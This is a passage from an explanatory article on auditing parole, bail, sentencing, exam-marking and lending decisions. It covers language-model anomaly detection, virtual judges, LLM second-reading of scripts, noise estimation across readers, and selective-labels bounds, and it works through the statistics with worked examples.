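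We can't use predictive accuracy to choose between the lists, because each grouping predicts 180 of the 200 decisions correctly. The choice depends on what the law treats as relevant, and California's regulations give the board fifteen rather vague factors, such as whether the crime showed "an exceptionally callous disregard for human suffering". Bell and colleagues suggest asking commissioners, candidates, lawyers and legislators which facts to include, then publishing the list along with the facts that were left out and why. That seems the right approach, though the similarity measure would then depend on negotiation as much as on statistics.

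### Looking for unusual language

Comparing outcomes requires a table of facts. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Parole Hearings using Language Models*, Todd, Voss and Hong (2020) tried to find suspicious hearings without such a table by looking for passages that would be out of place in a parole hearing.

They used GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Such a model estimates how likely each word is given the words before it, and its perplexity is a measure of how badly it predicted a passage. High perplexity alone isn't much use, because typing errors and broken sentences also cause it. Todd and colleagues therefore compared two copies of GPT-2, one of which they had trained further on 27,577 parole transcripts:

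anomaly score = perplexity of the parole-trained copy − 0.40 × perplexity of the original copy

The original's perplexity on parole transcripts was about two and a half times the other copy's, so multiplying it by 0.40 puts the two on the same scale. An ordinary passage might have a perplexity of 9 for the other copy and 23 for the original, which gives a score of about zero. A garbled passage might have 30 and 75, which also gives zero. A clearly worded insult might have 25 and 23, which gives a score of about 16. In one passage the method found, a commissioner asked a candidate whether he was "a smart ass".

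To test the method, students read 315 other transcripts and marked 179 odd passages. An experienced parole attorney agreed that 68 of them were procedural anomalies, signs that the hearing had departed from the guidelines. These made up about one in 1,200 of the 82,959 passages. A reviewer who read the 50 highest-scoring passages in each transcript would have found 68 percent of the anomalies. But 50 passages make up nearly half of an average transcript, so a reviewer picking passages at random would have found nearly half of the anomalies. With 20 passages per transcript, the method found 28 percent, compared with roughly 19 percent for random picks.

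This is a modest gain from a weak model, and a current one would probably do much better. But even a better model would still be detecting unusual wording, which is different from unfair treatment. A commissioner could politely refuse parole solely because of the gravity of the crime, which the law forbids, using phrases that appear in hundreds of other hearings. The test couldn't measure how many such cases the method misses, because the students were also looking for odd language. Improbable text also isn't always strange. *Oddballness* (Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz, 2024) points out that any particular deal of cards in bridge is extremely improbable but usually unremarkable. The paper's alternative score was better than low probability alone at finding grammatical errors, but these are very different from procedural errors.

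### Virtual judges

An ideal audit would give several judges the same case. Wang and colleagues approximated this by drawing on 2.6 million criminal cases to train a separate model, or "virtual judge", to imitate the judges in each of seven Chinese regions. Each model learned to predict the prison term from a description of the facts. All seven then predicted terms for the same test cases.

The Legal Inconsistency Coefficient measures how much the virtual judges' predictions differ. For each case, it divides the standard deviation of their predictions by the standard deviation of the real sentences in the test group, then averages the results over all the test cases. For example, if three virtual judges predict 6, 9 and 12 months, the standard deviation is 2.45 months. If the real sentences have a standard deviation of 10 months, the result for that case is 0.245.

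Wang and colleagues tested the coefficient on artificial data, giving every group the same cases but making some groups' sentences harsher and others' more lenient. The coefficient rose with the inconsistency they added, with correlations of at least 0.94. However, it was above zero even when they added none, because separately trained models make different mistakes. The real results therefore need to be compared with results from groups that should not differ. For some crimes, Wang and colleagues made this comparison by splitting one region's cases into seven random groups.

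| Crime | Seven regions | Seven random groups in one region | Male and female defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 | 0.220 |
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.216 |
| Traffic offences | 0.553 | 0.127 | 0.251 |
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | 0.698 | 0.145 | 0.351 |

Regional differences look substantial for traffic offences and picking quarrels, but most of the coefficient for theft and fraud would probably remain without any regional difference. Wang and colleagues also conclude that inconsistency is much smaller between male and female defendants than between regions. Part of that gap comes from the formula, which gives a result about a quarter lower for two virtual judges than for seven, even if every two judges disagree by the same amount. The last column is hard to interpret without random pairs for comparison.

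The coefficient describes groups of cases and does not flag single decisions. The virtual judges' predictions are too rough for an auditor to flag a sentence because it is far from what other regions' virtual judges predict. Wang and colleagues introduce the problem with two thefts of phones worth 4,000 yuan, one punished with six months in prison and the other with nine. Their virtual judges' predictions for theft were wrong by nearly seven months on average, more than twice the difference between those two sentences.

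Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, applied the same idea to individual judges. He used Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model from Meta, to extract facts from French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. The facts included what each parent asked for, what the child wanted and whether there was any abuse. He trained a separate model for each of 13 judges, and a general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. The best judge-specific model learned from far fewer rulings than the general model but had a higher F1 score, 92.85 percent compared with 82.63 percent. The judge-specific models also did worse on other judges' cases.

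That suggests judges have stable habits, but the evidence is weaker than the scores imply. The 92.85 is the highest of 13 results, and some judges had only about 60 rulings in their test sets. Many of the judges sat in different cities, so a model could have learned about local families and lawyers as well as the judge. Zambrano checked the extracted outcomes, but not the other facts, against 500 hand-labelled rulings. Anyone repeating the study should also keep siblings together in either the training set or the test set, since a model trained on one child's ruling can easily predict the ruling for a brother or sister.

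### Decisions that no simple rule explains

A model of a single judge can also flag decisions that are unusual for that judge. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case the magistrate decided whether to release the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front. The models were not language models. Their inputs came from the court's database and included age, charges and criminal history.

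For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues collected every small decision tree that fitted the decisions nearly as well as the best one. These collections, known as Rashomon sets, contained between 7 and 1,188 trees. The researchers called a decision "unexplainable" if every tree in the magistrate's set predicted it incorrectly, so they didn't have to choose between trees that were about equally accurate. In the example of the 200 parole cases, this method would flag only the five refusals that were on both lists.

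About 18 percent of the bail decisions were unexplainable. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of them and attributed every one to problems with the data. On one form, someone had ticked the boxes for two incompatible types of bond. One defendant had missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere, which the magistrate knew but the database did not show. Two family assaults looked alike in the database but led to different bail decisions. In one, a man had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and in the other, a man had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child. A language model that read the forms could have told these two cases apart.

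Finding a distinguishing detail in all 100 sampled decisions does not prove that the magistrates were consistent. Even if the sample was random, as many as 3 percent of the roughly 4,000 unexplainable decisions could have lacked such a detail. Magistrates can also nearly always write down something that distinguishes a case, and it may not have been the reason for their decision.

Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, found similar explanations with a model that reads clerks' notes and predicts what will happen at the next hearing in a criminal case. They trained and tested it on 2,533 cases from one American city. In a domestic abuse case, the model gave a 99.5 percent probability that the court would order the defendant to stay away from the victim. The court made no such order, and the clerk had written that it had no information about the victim. In another case,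 the model made a wrong prediction with 97 percent probability, and no one had brought the defendant from jail. Both cases involved a problem worth fixing, but in neither had a judge treated similar cases differently. Rosen and Culotta present them as illustrations and do not report how many of the model's other confident errors would be useful to a reviewer.

Manchanda and colleagues then removed the unexplainable decisions and fit a new tree for each magistrate. For 17 of the 21, the tree matched at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions, which they take as evidence that magistrates mostly behave like simple algorithms. But removing decisions that don't fit a rule is bound to make the rest fit better. For Judge 4, the best tree's accuracy rose from 66 to 92 percent after the removal.

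They also matched each magistrate's cases with similar ones. Two similar cases had the same outcome 76 percent of the time before the same magistrate, but only about 55 percent of the time before different magistrates. Manchanda and colleagues describe the second figure as close to random guessing, which wrongly assumes a benchmark of 50 percent. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of all cases, and two magistrates who each refused that often at random would agree 71 percent of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). Agreement can fall below 71 percent if some magistrates grant bonds far more often than others, so the 55 percent may mostly reflect level noise. Differences in caseloads may also contribute, since a model could guess from the facts which magistrate had a case somewhat more often than chance.

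The matching gave extra weight to age, which is questionable if age is something the audit should examine. The trees for Judges 4 and 9 disagreed on 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or younger. If one of those judges is unduly harsh on young people, comparing young defendants only with each other will make that judge look consistent.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The same problem arises on a larger scale when a whole institution shares a bias, because all of these methods use past decisions as the standard. Suppose a parole board grants parole to 90 percent of white candidates and 40 percent of Black candidates with the same record. If the auditor includes race when judging which candidates are similar, it will flag the refusal of a white candidate but not of a Black candidate, because most similar Black candidates were also refused.

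Leaving race out helps only if the other facts aren't proxies for it. In Hong's data, white candidates were more likely to have a private lawyer, so matching on the type of lawyer would bring part of the racial gap back into the comparison. Bell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If the tool learns from which flags led to a reversal and rarely flags Black candidates, it will have few reversals in their cases to learn from and will flag even fewer of them.

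This is why they insist on combining reconsideration with reconnaissance. Once an auditor has found a racial gap, the tool can predict each Black candidate's result as if the candidate were not Black and flag the refusals where this changes the prediction. No such adjustment is possible for a bias that affects everyone. If every commissioner gives too little weight to rehabilitation, refusing a rehabilitated candidate will look normal however the auditor defines similarity, and a set of virtual judges will agree with one another.

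### How many flags are real

Even with a good similarity measure, most flags can be false alarms if real anomalies are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 decisions are anomalous, and a tool flags 80 percent of those (its recall) and 5 percent of the ordinary ones (its false positive rate). It would flag 160 anomalous decisions and 490 ordinary ones, so about 75 percent of its flags would be false alarms.

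| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Ordinary | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flagged decisions are real anomalies, or about 25 percent. The tool is still useful, because 650 decisions picked at random would include about 13 real anomalies. A stricter threshold might reduce recall to 50 percent and the false positive rate to 1 percent. The tool would flag 198 decisions, about half of them real anomalies, but it would miss 100 instead of 40. Whether that is better depends on how long each review takes and how much harm an uncorrected decision does.

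As anomalies become rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the passages a tool flags. Todd and colleagues found about one anomaly per 1,200 parole passages. At that rate, 10,000 passages would contain about eight anomalies. A tool with 80 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate would flag six or seven of them, along with about 500 ordinary passages.

An auditor rarely knows how many anomalies there are, so Bell and colleagues recommend regularly sending reviewers some randomly chosen decisions along with the flagged ones. If reviewers reverse more of the random decisions than the flagged ones, the tool needs adjusting. Reviewers should not know which decisions were flagged, or the flag itself may persuade them that something is wrong. Random samples are also the only way to estimate what the tool misses, though this takes a lot of reading. In the example, a random sample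 of 500 unflagged decisions would contain about two anomalies.

Reversals are an imperfect measure of error because, as Stanford HAI's *A New Direction for Machine Learning in Criminal Law* (2021) points out, reconsideration is itself a decision. A board that is reluctant to admit mistakes will reverse few decisions, and its reviewers may be as inconsistent as the commissioners they check.

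## Having a model decide or grade the same case again

All the methods so far compare a decision with decisions in other cases, so a mistake that everyone makes looks normal. In a second-reading audit, a model instead decides the same case again. It receives the case record and the rules that the decision-maker had to apply, but not the original decision, which could sway it. The model gives its own mark or sentence, and a person reviews any case where the two decisions differ widely.

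Most of the evidence comes from grading, where answers are plentiful, the marking rules are written down and re-marking is already routine. The e-Assessment Association's *Assessment errors are nothing new* cites figures from Ofqual, England's exam regulator, for school exams in summer 2025. Reviews covered 4.6 percent of grades and changed about a quarter of those, 72,880 in all. But a review happens only when someone challenges a grade, so it doesn't help students who don't suspect a mistake, whereas a model could re-mark every script.

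Ofqual doesn't allow AI alone to determine a student's mark. But Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, says the regulator is "particularly supportive" of exploring the use of AI to check human marking. Tes (2024) reported that AQA, England's biggest exam board, planned to use AI marks to find markers whose marking had become inaccurate. Researchers at the University of Cambridge (2026) have suggested flagging university assignments where the AI and human marks differ widely.

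### How closely models agree with examiners

In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) tested models on 32,534 answers to mock exams set by their company, Medly AI. GCSEs are the national exams that students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently. The models received the question, the mark scheme and the answer, with a one-line instruction to mark the answer. The table shows agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means identical marks. Large differences in marks lower the score more than small ones.

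| Subject | Between the two examiners | Between the best model and an examiner |
|---|---|---|
| English Language | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Maths | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The English result is based on only eight questions, and picking the best model for each subject after seeing the results makes the models look slightly better than they are. But in maths and science, most of the models Fox and colleagues tested were about as consistent as a second examiner.

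A model can agree with both examiners more closely than they agree with each other. If each mark is the one the answer deserves plus an error, the gap between two examiners' marks comes from two human errors. Comparing an examiner with a model replaces one of those human errors with the model's, so the gap will usually be smaller if the model is less noisy than a person.

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, built a test on this idea. Two people had graded each of 570 computer vision exams at one university, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was only 1.64 marks from the average of the two. That comparison is too easy, since averaging two graders cancels some of their errors, so Habibullah and colleagues also compared the model's mark M with each grader's mark, G₁ and G₂:

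d = ½(|M − G₁| + |M − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|

Suppose two graders give a student 20 and 26. If the model gives 23, it is 3 points from each grader, and they are 6 points from each other, so d is 3 − 6 = −3. If the model gives 30, it is 7 points from them on average, so d is 7 − 6 = 1. Over many students, a third human who grades like the other two would average about zero. Gemini 3 Flash averaged −0.54, so adding it to the pool of graders would cause less disagreement than adding another person. GPT-5.5 was about the same as a human, and Claude Opus 5 disagreed with the graders more than a human would, at +1.13. Habibullah and colleagues stress that a low d means a grader is more reliable, not more correct, because the test only compares graders with each other.

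### Close marks that don't separate good work from bad

A model can also get close to human marks by learning which marks are typical. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five experienced markers graded 55 scripts, each made up of five short essays on topics such as the history of electricity. Two markers typically differed by 6.84 marks out of 100. The markers also ranked the scripts very differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

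Five models then marked the same scripts. When they had only the course's marking guidance, their combined mark differed from the human average by about 13 marks. Adding five example scripts with their marks reduced the difference to 3.2 marks, less than half the usual gap between two human markers. But the rank correlation with the human average was only 0.03. A model that gave every script 66, roughly the average human mark, would probably have come at least as close.

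A second reading by the model does little to help flag individual scripts in a course like this. If one marker gives a script 58 and the model gives it 66, nobody has a reliable ranking to show which mark is more accurate. The useful finding is how much the five human markers disagree, and the university could learn that without a model.

The models did much better on questions with definite answers. For 1,151 school and textbook physics questions, the rank correlations between their marks and human marks ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 when they had no solution to compare against, and from 0.82 to 0.89 when they were given one. However, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and real students' work may be harder to mark.

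*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) reports results between these extremes. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 undergraduate psychology assignments in March 2026. The best model's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. An earlier study of psychology marking found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between pairs of human markers on compulsory courses.

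All three models pulled marks towards the middle. On average, they gave 11.6 points more than the human marker to work the human had marked below 50, and 11.9 points less to first-class work (70 or above). Even a perfect model would show some of this pattern, because the lowest human marks include some that are too low by mistake. But the pattern would distort an audit, because a rule that flagged every gap of more than ten points would send much of the best and worst work to review and very little from the 60s, where the gaps were small. Comparing each gap with the usual gap for that human mark would spread the flags more evenly.

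### How the instructions affect the flags

Which decisions an audit flags also depends on the model's instructions. Habibullah and colleagues normally told the models to be strict but fair, but in one experiment they told them to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work and never to give partial credit if the task did not run correctly. Under these instructions, 14 of 17 open-weight models had an average error of at least 8 marks out of 35. Two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, gave practically every student zero, so an auditor who used either would have flagged nearly the whole class.

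The harsh instructions raised the error of the strongest commercial models much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error rose only from 1.86 to 2.75. On a second exam, in machine learning, the harsh instructions made seven of the 17 open-weight models more accurate, because those models had been grading too generously. Wording that works on one exam may not work on another, so an auditor has to test the instructions on the exam being audited.

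A model can also become harsher or more lenient over time. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that language models marking essays differ widely in severity, much like untrained human markers, and that providers can change or withdraw a model without notice. If flags double from one term to the next, the cause may be a software update rather than a change in the teachers' marking. Having the model re-mark the same old scripts each term would reveal this.

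### Whether the flagged scripts were wrongly marked

A flag shows only that two readings differ. Someone has to look at the script to find out which one is wrong, and the studies that did this reached different conclusions.

No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, blames teachers for their disagreements with its AI. The AI compares pairs of scripts and chooses the better one, and the company combines thousands of these choices into a scale from about 300 to 700. *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment in which teachers also made 133,983 comparisons. The AI agreed with 83 percent of the teachers' choices, about as often as teachers usually agree with each other. Only 324 disagreements were larger than 80 points on this scale. In the largest disagreement, a teacher had rejected a good piece of writing that was hard to read.

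No More Marking says that all the really big disagreements it has found were human errors. *Can you find the AI howler?* says that the company's staff reviewed these disagreements and asked the schools to do the same. But neither article says that the reviewers did not know which choice was the AI's, and the company has an interest in the result. Its help pages now tell schools how to look for AI errors, which it says typically occur on unusual responses, such as a very short answer to an essay task.

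Yeadon and colleagues found the opposite in their physics questions. They examined 22 answers on which all five models, working without a solution, completely contradicted the human mark. The models gave full marks to 13 answers that a human had given zero. These answers looked plausible and had sensible units, but the numbers were wrong. The models gave zero to the other nine, often because of rounding or different phrasing, though a human had given them full marks. One answer was 9.361 yards, where the textbook had 9.4.

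The comparison was somewhat unfair because only the human markers had the solutions. When the models had them too, undeserved full marks fell from 13 cases to two, but undeserved zeros rose from nine to 12. Five models agreeing against one person does not prove that the person is wrong.

*Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) also supports the model's marking over the humans', but with much less evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked 40 pieces of homework by ten students more strictly than the human graders, who were senior undergraduates. The course team compared the comments and concluded that the graders had mostly missed real errors, such as a wrongly transposed matrix.

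A model can also identify a mistake correctly but give the wrong mark for it. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), the model often found real errors in students' proofs but penalised them more heavily than the teaching assistants did. It also took marks off when students left out steps that the course allowed them to skip.

Sometimes graders disagree because the rules are ambiguous. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer in Thailand's bar exam that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The candidate had reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the marking regulations allow that omission to be treated as either decisive or minor. Three language models gave scores in between, closer to those of the two generous examiners. Rewriting the rule would fix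 the problem for every candidate, while sending the answer to another examiner would only add a fourth opinion.

New Zealand reverses this design, with a model marking first and people checking. In a pilot on about 35,000 responses to a national writing test, the model and human markers agreed about 80 percent of the time on whether a student had met the standard, according to the New Zealand Qualifications Authority. Its chief executive said in 1News' *AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025) that human markers agreed with each other at the same rate.

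For the May 2025 tests, NZQA hired 43 markers to re-mark scripts near the pass boundary without seeing the model's score. They also marked every script on which the model reported low confidence. Focusing on the boundary makes sense because a two-mark error there can change a result, while a ten-mark error elsewhere may not. If the marker and the model disagree, the human mark counts. This is a reasonable way to protect students, but it treats the model as wrong in every disagreement, so it can't show how often the model was right.

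These studies show that second readings can catch real marking errors, but not how often a flag is correct. None of them had a new panel read a mix of flagged and unflagged scripts without knowing which were flagged.

### Models and judges on the same cases

In experiments with judges, it is also hard to separate consistency from correctness. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences of 123 retired judges with those of GPT, Gemini and Claude in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. This is partly expected, because asking one model repeatedly is more like asking one judge repeatedly than asking 123 different people. A court that took every sentence from one model would probably still be more consistent.

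The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. All the models were closer to this average than the judges were, but they would not necessarily be closer to every plausible correct sentence, although the study suggests they would be. Suppose three judges give sentences of 4, 8 and 12 years, and a model gives 9. The model is one year from the average of 8, while the judges are 2.7 years from it on average. But if the right sentence is 5 years, the judges are wrong by 1, 3 and 7 years, an average of 3.7, and the model is wrong by 4. The study is good evidence that the models give typical sentences, but typical sentences are too harsh if judges as a group are too harsh.

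In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an experiment that 31 US federal judges had already taken part in. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case and varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in much the same way, while the judges had done the opposite.

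Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, for instance by telling it to consider sympathy or to predict how a panel of judges would rule. It still treated sympathy as legally irrelevant.

As an auditor, such a model would flag judges who depart from precedent to help a sympathetic defendant. If the law excludes sympathy, these are the decisions to review. But *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary written by Claude and edited by Posner and Saran, suggests that experienced judges may depart from precedent because they can tell when following it would be unjust. In that case, many of the flags would be mistaken. The experiment can't settle this, and it covers only one case and one fairly old model.

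*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study, compares recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 parole cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences. Because each case has only one human decision, the study can measure agreement but can't show whether the human decision-makers are consistent or who is right when they and a model differ. The sample is also small. If a third of the cases were drug offences, an agreement rate of 80 percent for that group would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

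### Estimating each reader's noise

With three readings of each case, an auditor can estimate how noisy each reader is without knowing the right answers. Suppose marker A is under audit, marker B is a second human and M is the model. All three mark the same large set of scripts, and each mark is the one the script deserves plus an error. Subtracting one reader's mark from another's cancels the deserved mark and leaves only the difference between their errors.

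If the errors are independent, the variance of the difference between two readers is the sum of their error variances. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, like the noise² in the equations at the start.) Suppose the variances are 25 for A − B, 20 for A − M and 13 for B − M. Adding the first two counts A's error variance twice and those of B and M once each. Subtracting the third removes B and M, which leaves twice A's error variance:

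A's error variance = (Var(A − B) + Var(A − M) − Var(B − M)) ÷ 2 = (25 + 20 − 13) ÷ 2 = 16

The same method gives an error variance of (25 + 13 − 20) ÷ 2 = 9 for B and (20 + 13 − 25) ÷ 2 = 4 for the model. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is 4 marks for A, 3 for B and 2 for the model.

This measures only noise. If reader A takes five marks off every script, none of the variances change, although A's average will be lower than the others'. If all three readers are five marks too harsh, the data will not show it.

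### When two readers make the same mistakes

The calculation fails if two of the readers tend to make the same errors. B and the model might both reward polished prose, or both pull marks towards the middle. Suppose the true error variances are 16 for A and 9 each for B and M, and the errors of B and M have a covariance of 3, so they tend to mark the same scripts too high or too low. A's differences from B and from M both have a variance of 16 + 9 = 25. But B and M agree more than they would if their errors were independent, so the variance of B − M is 9 + 9 − (2 × 3) = 12.

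| Reader | True error variance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | (25 + 25 − 12) ÷ 2 = 19 |
| B | 9 | (25 + 12 − 25) ÷ 2 = 6 |
| M | 9 | (25 + 12 − 25) ÷ 2 = 6 |

The formula adds the covariance between B's and M's errors to A's estimated error variance and subtracts it from the estimates for B and M. A really is the noisiest reader in this example, but the formula can also make a reader look noisier than others who are equally good. If all three had an error variance of 9 and the covariance were still 3, the estimates would be 12 for A and 6 each for B and M.

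This cannot be detected from the numbers, because three readers with independent errors and error variances of 19, 6 and 6 would also produce differences with variances of 25, 25 and 12.

The same ambiguity affects the evidence that different models share errors. Corsi and colleagues found that all three of their models gave a higher mark than the human, or all three gave a lower one, on 63.4 percent of assignments, compared with the 18.8 percent they would expect if the models' errors were independent. They conclude that checking one model's marks with another may only reinforce a shared error. But each assignment had only one human mark, which could be wrong. If a marker gives 55 to work that deserves 65, three accurate models will all appear to be ten marks too generous.

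A combined measure of sentence complexity and readability helped predict the marks of all three models but had no detectable relationship with the human marks. This is better evidence that the models share an error, unless the assignments were meant to test those qualities. The models also agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the human markers least.

People and models can share errors too, especially if they work from the same mark scheme. When Yeadon and colleagues gave their models deliberately wrong solutions to the school and textbook questions, the average error of the models' combined mark rose from 13 percent of the available marks, with no solution, to 32 percent. If a real mark scheme contained a mistake, the model and an obedient human marker would probably both follow it, and a marker who noticed the mistake would look unreliable.

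To solve this, the auditor needs marks from people who are unlikely to share the errors, such as a panel of senior examiners who discuss each script, are allowed to question the mark scheme and don't know who gave which mark. More readings of the same kind won't help. In the example with true error variances of 16, 9 and 9, comparing B's marks with the panel's would give an error variance of about 9, rather than the 6 that the formula gave. If the panel's marks are right, about 100 randomly chosen scripts should be enough to show the difference.

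## Comparing hiring, lending and release decisions with later outcomes

Some decisions can be checked against later events, whereas a second reading, or even a review by a panel of senior examiners, only compares opinions. A borrower repays or defaults, a new employee stays or leaves, and a person released from prison is or isn't arrested again. An outcome-based audit tests whether the people an institution accepted did as well as the decision implied, and whether it rejected others who would have done better.

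Decisions are hard to check against later outcomes because institutions see those outcomes only for the people they hired, lent to or released. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose a loan officer receives 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 48 of those borrowers default. The default rate among borrowers is 8 percent, but nobody knows how many of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, because the bank never lent to them.

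A model trained on the 600 approved borrowers can easily mislead an auditor about the 400 applicants who were refused. Suppose the officer visited every applicant with a poor credit history and approved only those whose shops looked busy, and most of them repaid. The visits aren't in the files, so the model rates applicants with poor credit histories as fairly safe, and the auditor concludes that the officer was wrong to refuse the people with quiet shops.

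The usual correction for an unrepresentative sample gives extra weight to the borrowers who most resemble the refused applicants. It can't help here, because the difference between the two groups was never recorded. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that such corrections often fail even when the record contains everything the decision-maker knew. For example, a bank that refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy has no such borrowers to give extra weight to.

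A bank could learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid by approving a small random sample of them. That costs money, and a parole board could hardly release people at random. A second-review programme, in which another underwriter reconsiders refused applications, also produces some of the missing outcomes, but only for the applicants the second underwriter approves.

### Learning from lenient decision-makers

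When cases are assigned to decision-makers at random, a lenient decision-maker's approvals show how some of the kinds of cases that a stricter colleague refuses turn out. Suppose a second, more lenient officer at the same bank also receives 1,000 applications, and a computer assigns both officers' applications at random.

| | Approved | Defaulted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officer | 600 | 48 | 400 |
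| Lenient officer | 800 | 80 | 200 |

The auditor trains a model to predict default from the files, ranks the lenient officer's 800 borrowers by predicted risk and removes the riskiest 200. That leaves 600 borrowers, as many as the strict officer approved, all with known outcomes. If only 30 of them defaulted, the files contained enough information to choose 600 borrowers with a 5 percent default rate, and the strict officer's 8 percent looks poor.

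In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) describe how earlier researchers used this method, known as contraction, to evaluate judges. Its main limit, they point out, is that if the most lenient member of a parole board releases 40 percent of candidates, contraction provides no direct check on the other 60 percent. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the differences between decision-makers to train the model as well as test it, but it too has outcomes only for cases that a decision-maker approved.

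### Putting limits on the missing outcomes

An auditor can put upper and lower bounds on the missing outcomes. Of the lenient officer's 1,000 applicants, 80 defaulted and 200 never got a loan. The total number of defaulters in this group could range from 80, if all 200 would have repaid, to 280, if none would have. Because the bank assigned applications at random, the strict officer's 1,000 applicants should contain about the same number. The strict officer approved 48 applicants who defaulted, so between 32 and 232 of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, or 8 to 58 percent.

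The range is wide, but without the lenient officer it would have run from 0 to 100 percent. Calculating it also requires no assumption about what the officers saw on their visits. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds for comparing algorithms with decision-makers who may have seen more than the record. Getting a single figure instead of a range requires assuming, among other things, that refused and accepted people with the same recorded facts would have had the same outcomes on average. That assumption would fail for the officer who visited the shops.

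Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, develops a test for whether a decision-maker makes systematic prediction mistakes, which bounds like these can illustrate. Suppose an officer will accept a risk of default of up to 12 percent. If the officer predicts risk accurately, everyone approved is below 12 percent and everyone refused is above it. The same must hold for the average risk of the approved and refused applicants in any group, whatever the officer learned on the visits. The auditor doesn't know the officer's limit, but can look for an approved group with a higher average risk than a refused group, which no limit could explain.

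For instance, suppose 15 percent of the market traders the strict officer approved defaulted. Each officer received 1,000 applications from café owners. The lenient officer approved 980 and 40 of them defaulted, so even if all 20 refused applicants would have defaulted, the total would be at most 60 in 1,000. The strict officer approved 500 and 10 of them defaulted, so at most 50 of the 500 refused café owners, or 10 percent, would have defaulted. The strict officer approved traders with a 15 percent default rate but refused café owners whose rate would have been at most 10 percent, so the officer must have misjudged at least one of the groups.

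This conclusion assumes that the officer cared only about repayment. If the bank had decided to support market traders, the officer might have made the same decisions while predicting both risks perfectly. Before running the test, the auditor therefore has to establish which characteristics may affect a decision regardless of what they predict about the outcome. Passing the test is weak evidence of good judgment, because wide bounds will hide all but the most obvious mistakes.

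### Why average outcomes can mislead about discrimination

The outcome test for discrimination, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker in 1957, compares the later outcomes of accepted people from different groups. If a lender's approved borrowers from one group repay more often than those from another, the lender may have held the first group to a higher standard. The test needs no control variables, so it avoids the problem of facts missing from a regression. But it can suggest discrimination where there is none and miss it where it exists, as these imaginary applicants show.

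| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 100 | 0 |
| 88% | 0 | 100 |
| 84% | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 100 | 0 |

A lender that approves everyone with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying applies the same standard to groups A and B. If its borrowers from group A repay 88 percent of the time on average and those from group B 86 percent, the outcome test suggests that it favours group B. If the lender instead approves everyone in group A but requires at least an 88 percent chance of repaying from applicants in group B, borrowers from both groups might repay 88 percent of the time. The test would then show no bias, although the lender is refusing people in group B who are more likely to repay than some of the people it approves in group A.

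A lender's standard can be inferred from the applicants who only just pass, but average outcomes also include people who would have passed under almost any standard. This problem is called infra-marginality. The threshold test, a later alternative to comparing averages, tries to estimate each group's distribution of risk and the standard applied to that group at the same time.

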